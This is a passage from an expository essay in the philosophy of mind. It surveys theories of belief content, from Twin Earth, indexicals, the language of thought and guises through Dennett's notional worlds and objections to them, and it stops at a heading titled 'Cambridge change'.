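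Tyler Burge argued that other people's use of a word can have the same effect. Bert believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, and his doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis affects only the joints. Ernie is physically just like Bert, but he grew up in a community where "arthritis" also covers a disease of the muscles, so nobody corrects him. Burge concludes that Bert has a false belief about arthritis, but that Ernie has no beliefs about arthritis and is thinking of something else, for which we have no word.

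Neither story has convinced everyone. Eddy Zemach objected that pointing at a lake in 1750 would not have singled out H₂O, and that Putnam stipulates that it did. Tim Crane and Gabriel Segal hold that Bert, who misunderstands the word, has the same idiosyncratic concept as Ernie, which one might call "tharthritis". If so, the two men believe the same thing. Experimental philosophers who put cases like these to people got conflicting answers.

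### Words such as "I"

The word "I" raises the same problem without any disputed chemistry. Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. Eventually he realised the sack was in his own trolley. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and he was that shopper, but he stopped only when he thought "I am making a mess." *The Components of Content* (Chalmers 1995) gives a similar example. Someone who believes "I am in danger" will run, but someone who believes that a certain person is in danger, and happens to be that person, may stay where he is.

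In that case one fact about Perry goes with two states of mind. Perry's example of Heimson is the reverse. Heimson is a madman who thinks he is David Hume, and we may suppose that his inner life matches Hume's as closely as we like. Both men think "I wrote the *Treatise*," but only Hume is right.

Kaplan described this by distinguishing an expression's character, which is a rule for finding what it contributes in a given context, from its content, which is what it contributes. The character of "I" is the rule that it refers to whoever is speaking. Its content is Hume when Hume uses it and Heimson when Heimson does. For Kaplan, character explains how a thought strikes the thinker, and content is what is true or false. Hume's and Heimson's thoughts have the same character but different contents.

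Dennett's argument can now be set out in steps:

1. If to believe is to stand in a relation to a proposition, then the thing that a believer grasps is also the thing that has a definite truth value.
2. Two people who are exactly alike inside grasp the same thing.
3. Two people who are exactly alike inside may differ in that one believes something true and the other something false.
4. If so, the things they believe that have definite truth values are different things.
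5. So what they grasp is not what has the truth value, and to believe is not to stand in a relation to a proposition.

Step 2 is the weak one. Philosophers call content narrow if it depends only on what is inside the believer, and wide if it also depends on the believer's surroundings. Burge and others hold that the content of most beliefs is wide, and someone who agrees with them can say that grasping a proposition also depends on the believer's surroundings. Whether a man is standing next to a bishop depends on more than the man, and perhaps whether he grasps a proposition about water does too. If so, the Earthling and her twin grasp different propositions without being able to tell.

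That is consistent, but it makes propositions less useful to psychology. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Colin McGinn objected that the Earthling and her twin go through the same motions for what seem to be the same reasons, so the difference in what they grasp doesn't seem to explain anything they do. Stephen Stich reasoned similarly in what he calls the Autonomy argument, which he looks back on in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*. He argued that psychology should deal only with what depends on a person's current, internal, physical state. If the usual verdict on Twin Earth is right, believing that water is wet does not depend only on that state, so psychology should do without that belief. Stich admits that he gave little support for the first premise because he thought it obvious.

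To explain why the Earthling walked to the lake, it helps to know that she is used to getting water there, which is a fact about her and a lake. Externalists reply to Fodor along these lines, saying that relations to distant things can be causes, if indirect ones. But a psychologist who wants to predict what she would do if we secretly moved her to Twin Earth has to ignore the difference between the liquids, because she would go on exactly as before. Dennett's argument therefore doesn't refute wide content, but it does show that the proposition someone believes, if it is wide, leaves out part of what we want to know about the believer.

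Dennett calls this part the organismic contribution, meaning what the believer, rather than the surroundings, supplies. The obvious place to look for it is the head.

### Sentences in the head

Kai reads in a textbook that the solar system has nine planets. He remembers what he knows about Pluto and says that there is some dispute about the number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to show why most philosophers of mind think of a belief as a representation in the believer's head. Kai's belief about Pluto seems to have caused his remark, and a stored representation could do that.

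Fodor developed this into the theory that the representations are sentences in an inner code, the language of thought. To believe something is to have a sentence of this code stored in one way, and to desire something is to have one stored in another. The brain can respond to the form of such a sentence without access to what it is about, just as a computer can sort a list of names without information about the people named. The theory suits the organismic contribution very well. The Earthling and her twin have the same sentence in their heads, while Oedipus has one sentence about Jocasta and a different one about his mother.

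Dennett objects to identifying beliefs by the form of sentences. If a belief is a particular inner sentence, two people with different inner codes can never believe the same thing, even if both believe that the earth moves and act on it in the same ways. We could avoid this by counting different sentences as equivalent when they have the same function. But deciding when they do is like deciding whether two programs in different computer languages are the same program, which we can't do by comparing the symbols.

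We also could not tell what somebody's inner sentences were about from their form alone. Dennett compares this with reading one text as two different stories, which is easiest to do by taking the proper names to refer to different people. The longer a book is, the harder it becomes to reinterpret its nouns and verbs, but the names can still be reinterpreted throughout. This is a problem because the puzzle is about which particular things a belief concerns.

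A system also may not need sentences. In a simple thermostat, the sensor's signal does not have to include a word for temperature, because nothing else comes down that wire. The place where the signal arrives partly serves the purpose of syntax. If the same wire also carried messages to refill the tank, the signals would need labels, and with enough kinds of message they would need something like grammar. How much grammar a given believer has is therefore a question for engineers and biologists, and we cannot answer it by noting that the believer has beliefs. In "True Believers" Dennett contrasts two views of belief. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus, and a physiologist could settle whether a person believes that there is milk in the fridge by finding the state in her brain. On the second, having a belief is more like having style or talent, and depends on interpretation.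 Dennett tries to keep something of both with the intentional stance. Once the stance has worked on a system, we look for inner states that we can interpret as representations.

Fodor had a good reply. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and people keep having thoughts that nobody has had before. Inner sentences built from reusable words would explain both facts, and it is hard to think of an explanation without something like sentences. But even if Fodor is right that we think in such sentences, his theory doesn't explain what makes two people's different inner sentences the same belief, or what makes a sentence about water concern H₂O.

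### The restaurant order

Dennett suggests that beliefs look so much like sentences because we have to put our thoughts and desires into words, which often makes them more exact. A man in a restaurant, for example, orders a two-egg mushroom omelette, some French bread and butter, and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. Without language he could hardly have formed so specific a desire, and nobody could have attributed it to him. But he has to say what he wants in order to get it, and he often cannot do that without being more specific than he needs to be. Several other lunches would have pleased him just as well. Dennett also imagines a customer who orders baked beans and is asked how many. The question is silly, but we answer milder versions of it all the time and hardly notice.

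Once he has ordered, the man acquires an interest in getting exactly what he asked for. McCarthy objects in his notes on *Dennett's "The intentional stance"* (1990) that this is a new desire, that the restaurant carry out the order, and that Dennett confuses it with the vaguer desire for food. Dennett comes close to saying the same thing. His point is that an observer who knows only the order will think the man wanted that exact lunch from the start.

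Dennett thinks the same thing happens with belief. A woman has crossed a footbridge every morning for years without worrying. After it collapses, an inquiry asks whether she believed that it would bear her weight, that the council had inspected it, or just that nothing would happen. She will choose one of these, and her answer will be more precise than anything that guided her across the bridge. If we collect answers like this and forget how we got them, it will seem obvious that she had sentences stored in her head. Dennett accepts that people sometimes believe of a particular sentence, words and punctuation included, that it is true, but he thinks these are special cases of belief and a poor guide to the rest.

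The example is a stronger objection to inner sentences than to propositions in general. A defender of possible worlds can say that the hungry man's desire corresponds to a large set of worlds, in which he eats an omelette, a steak, or anything else he would have enjoyed. No sentence on the menu picks out that set, but this shows only that the available sentences are limited. Dennett therefore needs his other arguments to make the case against sets of worlds.

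### Guises

Salmon thinks we need propositions. If Quine's "holding true" a sentence means believing the proposition the sentence expresses, his appeal to sentences changes nothing, and if it means something else, Quine has to say what. Alonzo Church's test is to translate the reports "Chris believes that the Earth is round" and "Chris holds true the sentence 'The Earth is round'" into French, leaving the quoted English words as they are. A French speaker who knows no English will learn from the first report what Chris thinks about the Earth, but from the second only that Chris has a certain relation to some foreign words.

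Salmon's propositions are Russell's, with real objects in them, so he has to deal with people who believe and disbelieve the same one. Kripke's example is Pierre, who grows up in France and accepts "Londres est jolie." Later he moves to London, picks up English from his neighbours and accepts "London is not pretty," without ever finding out that London is the city he used to call "Londres". He has made no mistake in logic. Salmon's solution is that a person always takes a proposition in some way or other, which he elsewhere calls a guise, and may fail to recognise it when it turns up in another. Belief is then a matter of accepting a proposition under at least one guise:

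A believes p if and only if there is a guise g such that A grasps p under g and accepts p under g.

Pierre accepts the proposition that London is pretty under the guise he acquired in France, but rejects it and accepts its negation under the one he acquired in London. Ralph likewise believes that Ortcutt is a spy, even while he sincerely says "Ortcutt is no spy." Salmon therefore rejects the principle that people believe only what they are prepared to accept when they understand it and think it over.

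Salmon's view implies that Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly. Most people would say that she doesn't, and Salmon has to hold that they are responding to something the belief report suggests rather than to its literal content. The formula also has a third term, the guise, which explains why Lois ignores Clark and gazes at Superman. The proposition can't explain this because it is the same in both cases. So Salmon keeps the proposition as a single thing with a definite truth value but uses the guise to distinguish Lois's two states of mind, which is roughly what Dennett said would have to happen.

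### Two contents for one belief

Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of content that a thought has. Its relational content is the familiar wide kind. Its notional content depends only on the thinker's internal state, governs the rational relations between thoughts, and has truth-conditions of its own. The claim about truth-conditions is the important one, because earlier defenders of narrow content, including Fodor, had often conceded that nothing narrow could have them.

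Chalmers starts from the idea that what a concept refers to depends on the world in two ways. If we discovered tomorrow that the stuff in our lakes had always been XYZ, we would say that water had turned out to be XYZ. But given that it is in fact H₂O, we say that water would still have been H₂O even if something else had filled the lakes. To represent both, he uses centred worlds, which are possible worlds with a particular person and time marked as the thinker's own position. Let F(v, w) be what a concept refers to in world w if the centred world v turns out to be the thinker's own. For "water":

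F(v, w) = H₂O, if H₂O fills the lakes around the centre of v

F(v, w) = XYZ, if XYZ fills the lakes around the centre of v

The concept then has two intensions:

primary: f₁(v) = F(v, v′), where v′ is v without its centre

secondary: f₂(w) = F(a, w), where a is the thinker's actual centred world

The Earthling and her twin have the same F, so they have the same primary intension. Their secondary intensions differ because a is different for each. The Earthling's picks out H₂O in every world, while her twin's picks out XYZ. Notional content comes from primary intensions and relational content from secondary ones.

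The distinction between primary and secondary intensions also deals with several of the older puzzles. The primary intension of "Hesperus" picks out, roughly, the bright object that appears in the evening sky, and that of "Phosphorus" the one that appears in the morning. In worlds where these are two objects, the primary intensions pick out different things, although both secondary intensions pick out Venus. Pierre's two concepts of London differ in a similar way. The primary intension of "I" picks out whoever is at the centre, which is why Perry's thought about himself was new to him.

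This is probably the best attempt to give narrow content a subject matter, but it does not quite meet Dennett's demands. Hume and Heimson have the same notional content, which is true at any centred world whose central person wrote the *Treatise*, so it is true at Hume's and false at Heimson's. Notional content therefore has truth-conditions, but it has a definite truth value only once we add the thinker's position. Arithmetic is still a problem, since 91 is not prime at any world, centred or not.

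It is also hard to say what the primary intension of a word is. Chalmers suggests that "water" picks out the dominant clear, drinkable liquid that is causally connected in the right way to the person at the centre. He asks what it would refer to if the lakes contained both liquids, or if the rain differed from what people drink. He doubts that any description of manageable length would cover every case. But he thinks that thinkers can usually say what they would be referring to, given enough information about a world. Someone who shares Zemach's doubts about what "water" meant in 1750 may be less confident. Dennett gives up on assigning contents to beliefs one at a time and instead describes the believer's whole "notional world".

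### Comparing the believer with the speaker

Stich (1983), in *A Content Theory of Belief*, starts from what a speaker does when she reports a belief. When Ann says, "Sam believes that the dam will hold," she is, on Stich's account, in a way acting out a state that she might be in herself. She says that Sam is in the state that would underlie her words "the dam will hold" if she were saying them sincerely. Belief thus connects Sam with an inner state of his own, and Ann uses her own sentence as a sample.

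Stich cannot define the relevant state as the one that causes *sincere* utterances of a sentence, because speaking sincerely means saying something because one believes it, so the definition of belief would be circular. He also cannot rely on actual utterances, because it makes sense to say that someone believes Buckingham Palace is full of pickles, though probably nobody has ever sincerely asserted it. He therefore supposes that a common kind of causal process produces most assertions, and has the speaker imagine producing one in that way. Several beliefs may contribute to such a process. For example, a person may say that Ouagadougou is the capital of Upper Volta partly because she believes that somebody has just asked. But one belief plays the central part each time, and someone who reports a belief is saying that the believer is in a state identical in content to that one.

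Stich agrees with Fodor that beliefs are internal states with parts. For example, the belief that water is H₂O and the desire for a glass of water both contain the same concept of water. But he finds nothing in the ordinary notion of belief that requires these parts to form a sentence. He also denies that "believes" has separate de re and de dicto senses, and readily accepts that this makes most philosophers who wrote on the subject in the previous thirty years wrong.

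Stich later weakens identity of content to similarity, with good reason. A chemist believes that salt is sodium chloride, and so does a man who once heard a chemist say it and remembers nothing else about sodium. The two are alike in the way that matters if the man is filling in a quiz, but not if he is about to run an experiment, when we might hesitate to say that he believes it at all. Riki Heck likewise sees no general reason why "N believes that S" should be true only if the speaker's sentence has exactly the content of one of N's beliefs. On the propositional-attitude model, there ought to be a further fact about whether the chemist and the man believe the same proposition, but on Stich's view there is nothing more to know once we know how their states resemble each other and why somebody is asking.

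The comparison works less well when the speaker has no suitable state of her own. A small child who hears her father talking about tax law can rightly say that he believes *something* about it, but no sentence of hers would express a state like his. Stich could reply that she is saying only that some sentence would express such a state, perhaps if a better-informed speaker said it. That seems reasonable, but then the speaker in the comparison is no longer always the person making the report.

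## Notional worlds and notional objects

Stich compares the speaker with the believer one belief at a time, whereas Dennett starts with everything the agent believes. He wants the psychologist to describe the whole world the agent seems to live in, and only then to say how much of it corresponds to anything real. He calls that world the agent's notional world and the things in it notional objects.

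### From the agent to its world

A hotel guest wakes in the dark and reaches to his left for the lamp. There is no lamp there, and he knocks over a glass of water. At home his lamp stands on the left. A theorist who had never seen his home could still work out something about it from the way he is set to act, and Dennett's method extends that kind of inference to the whole agent:

1. Hold the agent's internal constitution fixed as it is now, including its memories and habits. Ignore where the agent is and how it came to be this way.
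2. Imagine it in one environment after another, and ask how well its actions would work out in each.
3. Take the environments to which it is best fitted, and describe them.

For the guest, these environments include a lamp on the left of the bed. His reach alone would not show this, since he might have wanted a telephone. But he also feels for a switch, and he is ready to shut his eyes against the light. The theorist has to consider everything the agent is disposed to do, because almost any single action would suit many different worlds.

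The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* (2002) states the proposal using centred worlds, the possible worlds with a marked person and time that Chalmers also uses. Let S be an agent:

N(S) = the set of centred worlds to which S, as now constituted, is best fitted

The narrow contents of S's mind are the propositions true at every world in N(S). Two agents who are internally alike have the same N(S) by definition, so the Earthling and her twin share a notional world.

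The method has two advantages over its rivals. The theorist doesn't need to know the wide contents of the agent's beliefs first, and the agent doesn't need to answer questions. Chalmers's method requires a thinker's verdicts on imagined scenarios. A dog can't give these, but one can observe what sort of house it is ready to live in.

A drawback is that N(S) represents the agent's whole view of the world, which may not be divisible among particular states of the agent. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson compare belief to a map. A map shows which island is largest by showing the sizes of all of them, and no separate piece of it carries that information. Similarly, we can say that the guest takes the lamp to be on his left, since it is on the left throughout N(S), without finding a brain state that is this belief and no other. This is a problem for anyone who wants to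 explain his reaching by citing one inner cause, but it suits Dennett, who thinks much of the apparent separateness of beliefs comes from the sentences we use to report them.

### Describing it like a novel

Dennett compares a theorist's description of someone's notional world with a critic's account of a novel. A critic can say that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street without believing that any such detective lived there. Likewise, a psychologist can describe a haunted house in someone's notional world without believing in ghosts.

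The comparison also shows how a notional world can include details that no one has put into words and still have gaps. Voltaire never mentions that Candide has blood in his veins, but any sensible reader assumes he does. But nothing settles how many hairs Holmes has on his head. Similarly, the guest's lamp may have a working bulb that he has never thought about, but no particular serial number.

Unlike a reader of a novel, however, the psychologist has no text to work from, only an agent. A frog, for example, might snap at flies and also at lead pellets rolled past it. We could describe its notional world as containing flies, or as containing small dark moving things that are good to eat. The frog is equally well suited to a pond that fits either description. The first description makes it easier to explain why the frog has this habit, while the second makes it easier to predict what the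 frog will do in a laboratory. Two competent theorists might therefore write different "novels" about the same frog, and the method would not tell us which to prefer.

### Matching

Once the theorist has described the notional world, she can compare it with the real one. A notional object may match one real thing, several or none, and the match may be good or bad. A woman's notional brother normally matches her real brother well, since most of what is true of one is true of the other. If she mistakes twins who work alternate days in a bakery for one assistant, her single notional assistant matches both twins. Conversely, Ralph's notional world contains two men, one in a brown hat and one at the beach, who both match Ortcutt. Le Verrier's notional planet Vulcan matches nothing.

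On this view, a belief is about a real thing if the thing matches a notional object closely enough. Since there is no sharp boundary for what counts as close enough, there is also none between beliefs that are about a real thing and beliefs that are not.

But the match must depend on more than resemblance. Suppose a commuter believes that the man who nods to him on the platform every morning is a retired judge with a limp. He is actually a young baker with a twisted ankle. In another town there is a retired judge with a limp who looks just like the baker. The commuter's notional judge resembles the real judge more than the baker, but the commuter's mistaken beliefs are surely about the baker. Kaplan would say that this is because the baker was the source of the commuter's ideas. A defender of notional worlds can say instead that we should line up the two worlds with the commuter at the centre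 of both. The baker then matches the notional judge because he stands in the same place on the platform.

In his *Comments on Dennett's "Beyond Belief"*, McCarthy remarked that correspondences in which the centres do not coincide also deserve attention. Such correspondences matter when people are mistaken about where they are.

A notional object that matches nothing in the real world can still guide behaviour well. A child who believes that Santa Claus is coming tonight expects presents in her stocking. She finds them there in the morning, even though the Santa who fills the stocking in her notional world does not exist.

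### Shakey's Pizza Parlor

Dennett tells a story, which he calls a ballad, about an agent who cannot tell that two real things match one notional object. Tom is in the Costa Mesa, California, branch of Shakey's, a pizza chain, when somebody slips him a drugged drink and moves him to the very similar branch in Westwood. Believing he is still in Costa Mesa, he makes various errors about which things he is referring to. Once he hears what has happened, he promptly gets his bearings.

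A few invented details make the errors easier to follow. In Costa Mesa, Tom ate a pizza and hung his jacket by the door. In Westwood, he finds himself at a table with a candle on it and eats a second pizza. Here are some of his beliefs:

- *There is a candle on this table.* This concerns Westwood. He is looking at the candle, and he is right.
- *The waiter who brought my first pizza had a moustache.* This concerns Costa Mesa. He is remembering a man who works there, and Westwood has nothing to do with it.
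- *I have been in this restaurant since seven o'clock.* If "this restaurant" is the one he can see, the belief concerns Westwood and is false. If it is the one he walked into at seven, it concerns Costa Mesa and is still false, since he is not there any more.
- *My jacket is hanging by the door.* His memory of hanging it up comes from Costa Mesa, where the jacket still is. But the door he will walk to when he wants it is in Westwood. The belief is true of one restaurant and false of the other.
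- *This restaurant makes good pizza.* He formed this opinion by eating one pizza in each.

For the last two beliefs, there seems to be no good answer to which restaurant Tom has in mind. He has a single notional restaurant, and two real ones match it. His notional world matches Westwood if we lay it over the real one with Tom at the centre of both, but most of it matches Costa Mesa if we line the two up by the events of his evening. The belief about the candle depends on what Tom can see now, so it fits Westwood better, and the belief about the waiter depends on what he remembers, so it fits Costa Mesa better. The belief about the pizza depends equally on what he sees and what he remembers.

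We already know everything relevant to this question, including where Tom has been, what he ate there, what caused each of his thoughts and what he would do next. On Dennett's view there is nothing further to discover, because "about" only summarises facts of this kind, and here they do not settle the answer. He treats words the same way elsewhere in *The Intentional Stance*. In his example, people who live by a swamp call its gas "glug". The gas is methane, and they have never met any other gas that burns. They then come across acetylene and call it "glug" too. According to Dennett, nothing settles whether they have made a mistake, because nothing settles whether their word had meant methane or any gas that burns.

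Tom's words "this restaurant" may simply refer to the one he is sitting in. If so, when he says aloud that this restaurant makes good pizza, he is praising the kitchen in Westwood. But the same rule may not fit his belief, because if he decides on the strength of it to come back tomorrow, he will drive to Costa Mesa. Kaplan's causal condition does not settle which restaurant the belief is about either, because both played a significant part in how Tom came by his idea of the place.

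When Tom learns about the move, his one notional restaurant becomes two, and he divides his memories between them. Ralph would go through the opposite change if he found out about Ortcutt, since his two notional men would become one. In neither case does anything happen to a restaurant or to Ortcutt. (McCarthy, who was not sure that artificial intelligence needed a solution to Tom's problem, later tried to design a memory in which the correction would require few changes.)

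### Intentional objects

Brentano said that every mental act is directed at an object, which later writers call its intentional object. Notional objects differ from intentional objects in important ways, though the two are easily confused.

The British philosopher Tim Crane has defended intentional objects. Gorman (2006), in *Talking About Intentional Objects*, explains Crane's view with an example. Sophie says that she has a dog, and Teresa believes her, but Sophie is lying. Crane holds that Teresa is thinking about Sophie's dog, which does not exist. He has two main reasons for not saying that she is thinking about nothing. First, that answer would leave out the difference between a thought about Zeus and a thought about Pegasus. Second, we need the notion of an object to say what two thoughts have in common when they represent one thing in different ways.

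Crane distinguishes a substantial notion of an object, as in "physical object", from a schematic one, as in "object of attention". Objects of attention are not a particular kind of thing, since a boat, a smell or a number can become one when somebody attends to it. Crane therefore does not think that Sophie's dog is a ghostly sort of dog. Gorman objects that this explains how a boat that exists can become an object of attention, but not how there can be an object of attention when nothing is there to become one.

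Gorman proposes that talk about an intentional object is talk about the state of mind. "Sophie's dog is the object of Teresa's thought" means that one truth-condition of Teresa's thought is that Sophie has a dog. Similarly, "The average girl in the class is over five feet tall" is about the heights of all the girls in the class, although it looks like a remark about one girl. If Teresa likes the dog, her liking isn't true or false, but it presupposes a belief that there is such a dog, and that belief has truth-conditions.

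Dennett would probably welcome the general idea, since he too replaces a mysterious object with a description of the believer. But Crane and Gorman begin with a single thought and ask what it is directed at, whereas Dennett derives a notional object from a description of everything the agent is set to do, and the agent need not be having any thought about it. The two notions also differ when the object is real. If Teresa thinks about Sophie herself, then for Crane the intentional object of her thought is the real woman. The notional Sophie is still only a figure in the theorist's description, who may or may not match the real one.

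### De objecto attitudes

Rebuschi and Tulenheimo (2011), in *Between De Dicto and De Re*, use logic to describe beliefs about particular things that may not exist. They start from an ambiguity in sentences with two quantifiers. In "For every number there is a greater number", the greater number may change with the first one, and the sentence is true. If the same greater number has to serve for every first number, the sentence is false. They mark the second reading with a slash:

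∀x ∃y (y > x)

∀x (∃y/∀x) (y > x)

The slash means that we must choose y independently of x.

"Ralph believes that" also works like a quantifier. It means "in every world compatible with what Ralph believes". The slash can therefore apply to it too, which gives a third reading of "Ralph believes that someone is a spy":

de dicto: Bᵣ ∃x Spy(x)

de objecto: Bᵣ (∃x/Bᵣ) Spy(x)

de re: ∃x Bᵣ Spy(x)

On the de dicto reading, each of Ralph's belief worlds contains a spy, but the spy may be a different person in different worlds. On the de objecto reading, the spy is the same individual in all of them, but need not exist in the actual world. The de re reading adds that this individual actually exists.

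For knowledge, the de objecto and de re readings coincide. What a person knows is true, so the actual world is among the worlds compatible with it, and anyone who exists in all those worlds exists in the actual one. Beliefs can be false, so for them the two readings can differ. Rebuschi and Tulenheimo give the example of a boy, Leon, who believes that Santa Claus has received his letter. The belief is not de re, because there is no Santa Claus, but "de dicto" seems wrong too, because Leon does not merely believe that somebody brings the presents and has received his letter. They also mention a couple who talk about "our house", meaning a house they intend to build.

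The definition of de objecto belief requires one individual to appear in every world compatible with the belief. Dennett's method will rarely yield such an individual, so a notional object is usually not what a de objecto belief is about. With his constitution held fixed, Ralph would get on just as well in a world where the man in the brown hat was somebody exactly like Ortcutt. N(Ralph) therefore includes worlds with either man, and no single individual is the spy in all of them. The part the man plays stays the same from world to world. In this respect a notional object is like a character in a story, who is whoever does the things described in the story.

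Rebuschi and Tulenheimo foresee a difficulty of this kind. If for every individual in a belief world there were another belief world with a lookalike in that individual's place, nobody would have de objecto beliefs. They answer that nobody would have de re beliefs either, so philosophers who accept de re belief have no special reason to worry. That is a fair answer to most of their readers, but it will not persuade Dennett, who is trying to get rid of de re beliefs.

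### Two men and one witch

In Geach's sentence about the sick mare, Hob and Nob seem to be thinking about the same witch, though there is no witch. If each man has his own notional world, each world contains its own notional witch, and it is not obvious in what sense the two witches are the same.

Rebuschi and Tulenheimo offer a formula for a simpler sentence of this type, "Nob believes that a witch Hob believes to exist is angry". Let ACT mean that what follows is to hold at the actual world:

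Bₕ (∃x/Bₕ) [Witch(x) & ACT Bₙ Angry(x)]

The first part picks out one individual who is a witch in all of Hob's belief worlds. ACT then takes us back to the actual world, so the next part describes what Nob really believes, not what Hob thinks Nob believes. In all of Nob's belief worlds, that individual is angry. The formula doesn't require any witches to exist, but it does require one merely possible witch to be in both men's belief worlds, and it doesn't specify what makes her the same individual in both.

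Resemblance does not determine whether two people have the same notional object in mind. Rebuschi and Tulenheimo describe two drunkards in an empty street. One points and asks the other whether he saw that strange cat. The other points to the same spot and says it's a cow. Their notional animals have little in common, but the men seem to be disagreeing about one thing. Conversely, two villagers who have never met could each imagine a red-haired witch who hates livestock, but we would not say that they had the same witch in mind.

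The drunkards share a place and a conversation. Hob and Nob may share a rumour. Kamp (2022), in *Sharing real and fictional reference*, considers a father and his three-year-old talking about Santa. The child takes the talk to be about the real world while the father treats it as make-believe, yet both seem to use the name in much the same way. People have also used the name "King Arthur" for centuries while disagreeing about whether it belongs to a historical figure. In all these cases, a shared practice of using a name, or one person's response to another, links the speakers.

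That suggests a reasonable account of Geach's sentence. We say that Hob and Nob are thinking about the same witch if their notional witches come from the same talk, whatever else the two men have added. But this shared origin is a historical fact, and the psychologist set history aside in step 1. The men's notional worlds would be the same if each had invented his witch separately, so notional worlds alone cannot explain what makes Geach's sentence true. Dennett can reply that they don't have to, because "the same witch" is part of the speaker's description of how two people are connected, and a psychologist can predict what Hob will do about the mare without it.

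### The porcupine's quills

Stalnaker raised a more serious objection to the method itself, that the environment that suits an agent need not be the one it believes it is in. The course handout *What's in the head* (2025) gives his example of a porcupine, whose quills suit it to a world with predators. If the porcupine is oblivious to predators, we should not put any into its notional world, but the method seems to put them there anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case of a baby that jerks its hand away from anything very hot. This is useful only in worlds where heat does damage, but it doesn't follow that the baby *believes* that heat does damage.

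Desires are also a problem, because the method can describe the world a person wants instead of the one she thinks she is in. Suppose a woman believes that a maniac is trying to kill her. She would do much better in a world without him, so if "best fitted" means "would do best", her notional world does not contain the maniac who terrifies her.

Stalnaker suggested a more charitable reading of Dennett, in which the relevant worlds are the ones the agent is best prepared to cope with. The frightened woman has bolted the door and is hiding in a cupboard with a telephone. These precautions make sense if there is a killer outside but would be wasted effort in a safe house, so on this reading the maniac is back in her notional world. But an agent can be prepared for something without believing it will happen. Someone who has trained in martial arts is prepared for attackers she doesn't expect to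 meet, and the porcupine is still prepared for predators.

One could try to exclude such cases by counting only preparations that the agent would drop on finding out that they were unnecessary. The hotel guest stops reaching to the left once he has found the lamp on the right. The woman comes out of the cupboard when the police tell her that they have caught the man. The porcupine keeps its quills whatever happens, and the baby goes on pulling its hand away. The martial artist keeps her skill even if she learns that crime has vanished from her town. This test sorts the examples correctly, but "finding out" already involves belief, a circularity that would be fatal if the aim were to define belief without mentioning it. Dennett can accept this more easily, because the intentional stance assigns beliefs and desires together and assumes from the start that the agent is more or less rational.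 But he must then give up the claim that we can tell from fitness alone what the agent's notional world contains.

Stalnaker also doubts that we should want a description of an agent that leaves out its surroundings. When somebody goes about his business in Boston, we don't expect a full explanation of his movements to avoid mentioning Boston. Similarly, he notes that a mark in the sand is a footprint only if a foot made it. We could define a "narrow footprint" as any mark shaped like a foot, whatever its cause, but we would still need to know what feet are normally like. A notional world may depend on outside facts in the same way, since the theorist describes it in words she learned in the real world.

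A blog post called *Stalnaker against internalism* defends the inward-looking classification with three microbes. Oscar and Twoscar both live on simple sugars, Oscar in a dish with glucose and Twoscar in a dish with fructose. Invoscar lives on double sugars such as lactose, but only if there are simple sugars nearby, as there are in Oscar's dish next door. If we classify the microbes by the actual stuff they depend on, Oscar goes with Invoscar, because both need the glucose in Oscar's dish. If we classify them by what is inside them, Oscar goes with Twoscar, because both need some simple sugar nearby. We need the second classification to predict that Oscar would do well in Twoscar's dish.

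This seems right as far as it goes. Oscar and Twoscar share something, and a psychologist interested in what agents would do in other environments has good reason to describe it. It is harder to say what the description should contain. Oscar would also thrive if something other than sugar affected him in the same way, or if a demon directly kept him in a state of well-being. If all such situations count, his notional world contains hardly anything except Oscar's being in the state he is in. The post proposes comparing only a limited range of situations, which context helps to select and which excludes the demons. A notional world then depends on both the agent's internal state and the range of alternatives the theorist thinks worth considering.

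### Contradictory beliefs

People sometimes believe things that cannot all be true. No possible environment fits all of such a person's beliefs, so it seems that none can be her notional world.

Describing beliefs by their notional objects removes some apparent contradictions. Pierre's two beliefs about London contradict each other only if we describe them by the city they concern. His notional world contains two cities, a pretty one he heard about in France and an ugly one where he lives, and such a world is possible. This is one of the best arguments for positing notional worlds.

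Other contradictions are real. A shopkeeper tells customers that the post office closes at five, but he plans his own errands as if it closed at six. Giving him two notional worlds, one for each activity, is artificial when both beliefs guide him in a single conversation. Philosophers have similarly divided inconsistent novels into parts that are each consistent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Modal Fictionalism* point out that some impossible stories are hard to divide in this way.

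Arithmetic is a problem here, as it was for propositions, and a single false belief is enough to cause it. If Ann believes that 189, which is 7 times 27, is prime, there is no world in which she is right, even if we divide her beliefs into groups. Every truth of arithmetic holds throughout N(Ann), whoever Ann is, so the definition implies that no one is ever wrong about arithmetic.

McCarthy's *Comments* contain a promising answer to this. He regards notional worlds as partial worlds, which leave many questions open and which there may be no consistent way to complete. Ann's partial world can include 189 among the primes as long as it leaves out the result of dividing 189 by 7. A novelist could write a story in which a mathematician proves that 189 is prime, and we could easily follow the plot if no character did the division.

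Partial worlds fit the comparison with novels very well, but the method of constructing notional worlds less well. Step 2 tells the theorist to imagine Ann in various environments, and nobody can imagine her in one where 189 is prime. In every environment, 189 tiles can be arranged in 7 equal rows with none left over. The theorist can still write that 189 is prime in the description of Ann's world, but she will do so because Ann says it is, or has put it on a list of primes, and not because she worked out where Ann would do best.

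### The world in a subject's own reports

Dennett later relied much more on what people say. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991) he proposed that psychologists study experience using a method he called heterophenomenology, roughly the study of how things seem to somebody else. The experimenter records what a subject says about her experience, treats the record as a text, and works out from it the world as the subject describes it. At this stage the experimenter neither accepts nor rejects what the subject says, and only later asks what in the brain or the surroundings, if anything, corresponds to the things described.

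The result resembles a notional world. Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, describes it in similar terms, as an account of "the believed-in entities" and only sometimes and indirectly of what is going on inside the subject. For example, someone looking at a street may report that she sees it in sharp detail all the way to the edges. The experimenter then includes a uniformly detailed scene in the description of how things seem to the subject. But Dennett points out in the same essay that the visual field has gaps, that its resolution falls off steeply away from the centre, and that the visual system does not record it for comparison from one moment to the next. The experimenter should therefore look for whatever makes the subject believe in the detailed scene, rather than assume there is a detailed picture in her head.

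A theorist who relies on a subject's reports does not need to work out what the subject is best fitted to. If the subject says that there is a maniac outside or that 189 is prime, she includes that in the description. But the method does not work on frogs or babies, and a report of an experience, like the lunch order, may be more definite than whatever prompted it.

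## Cambridge change

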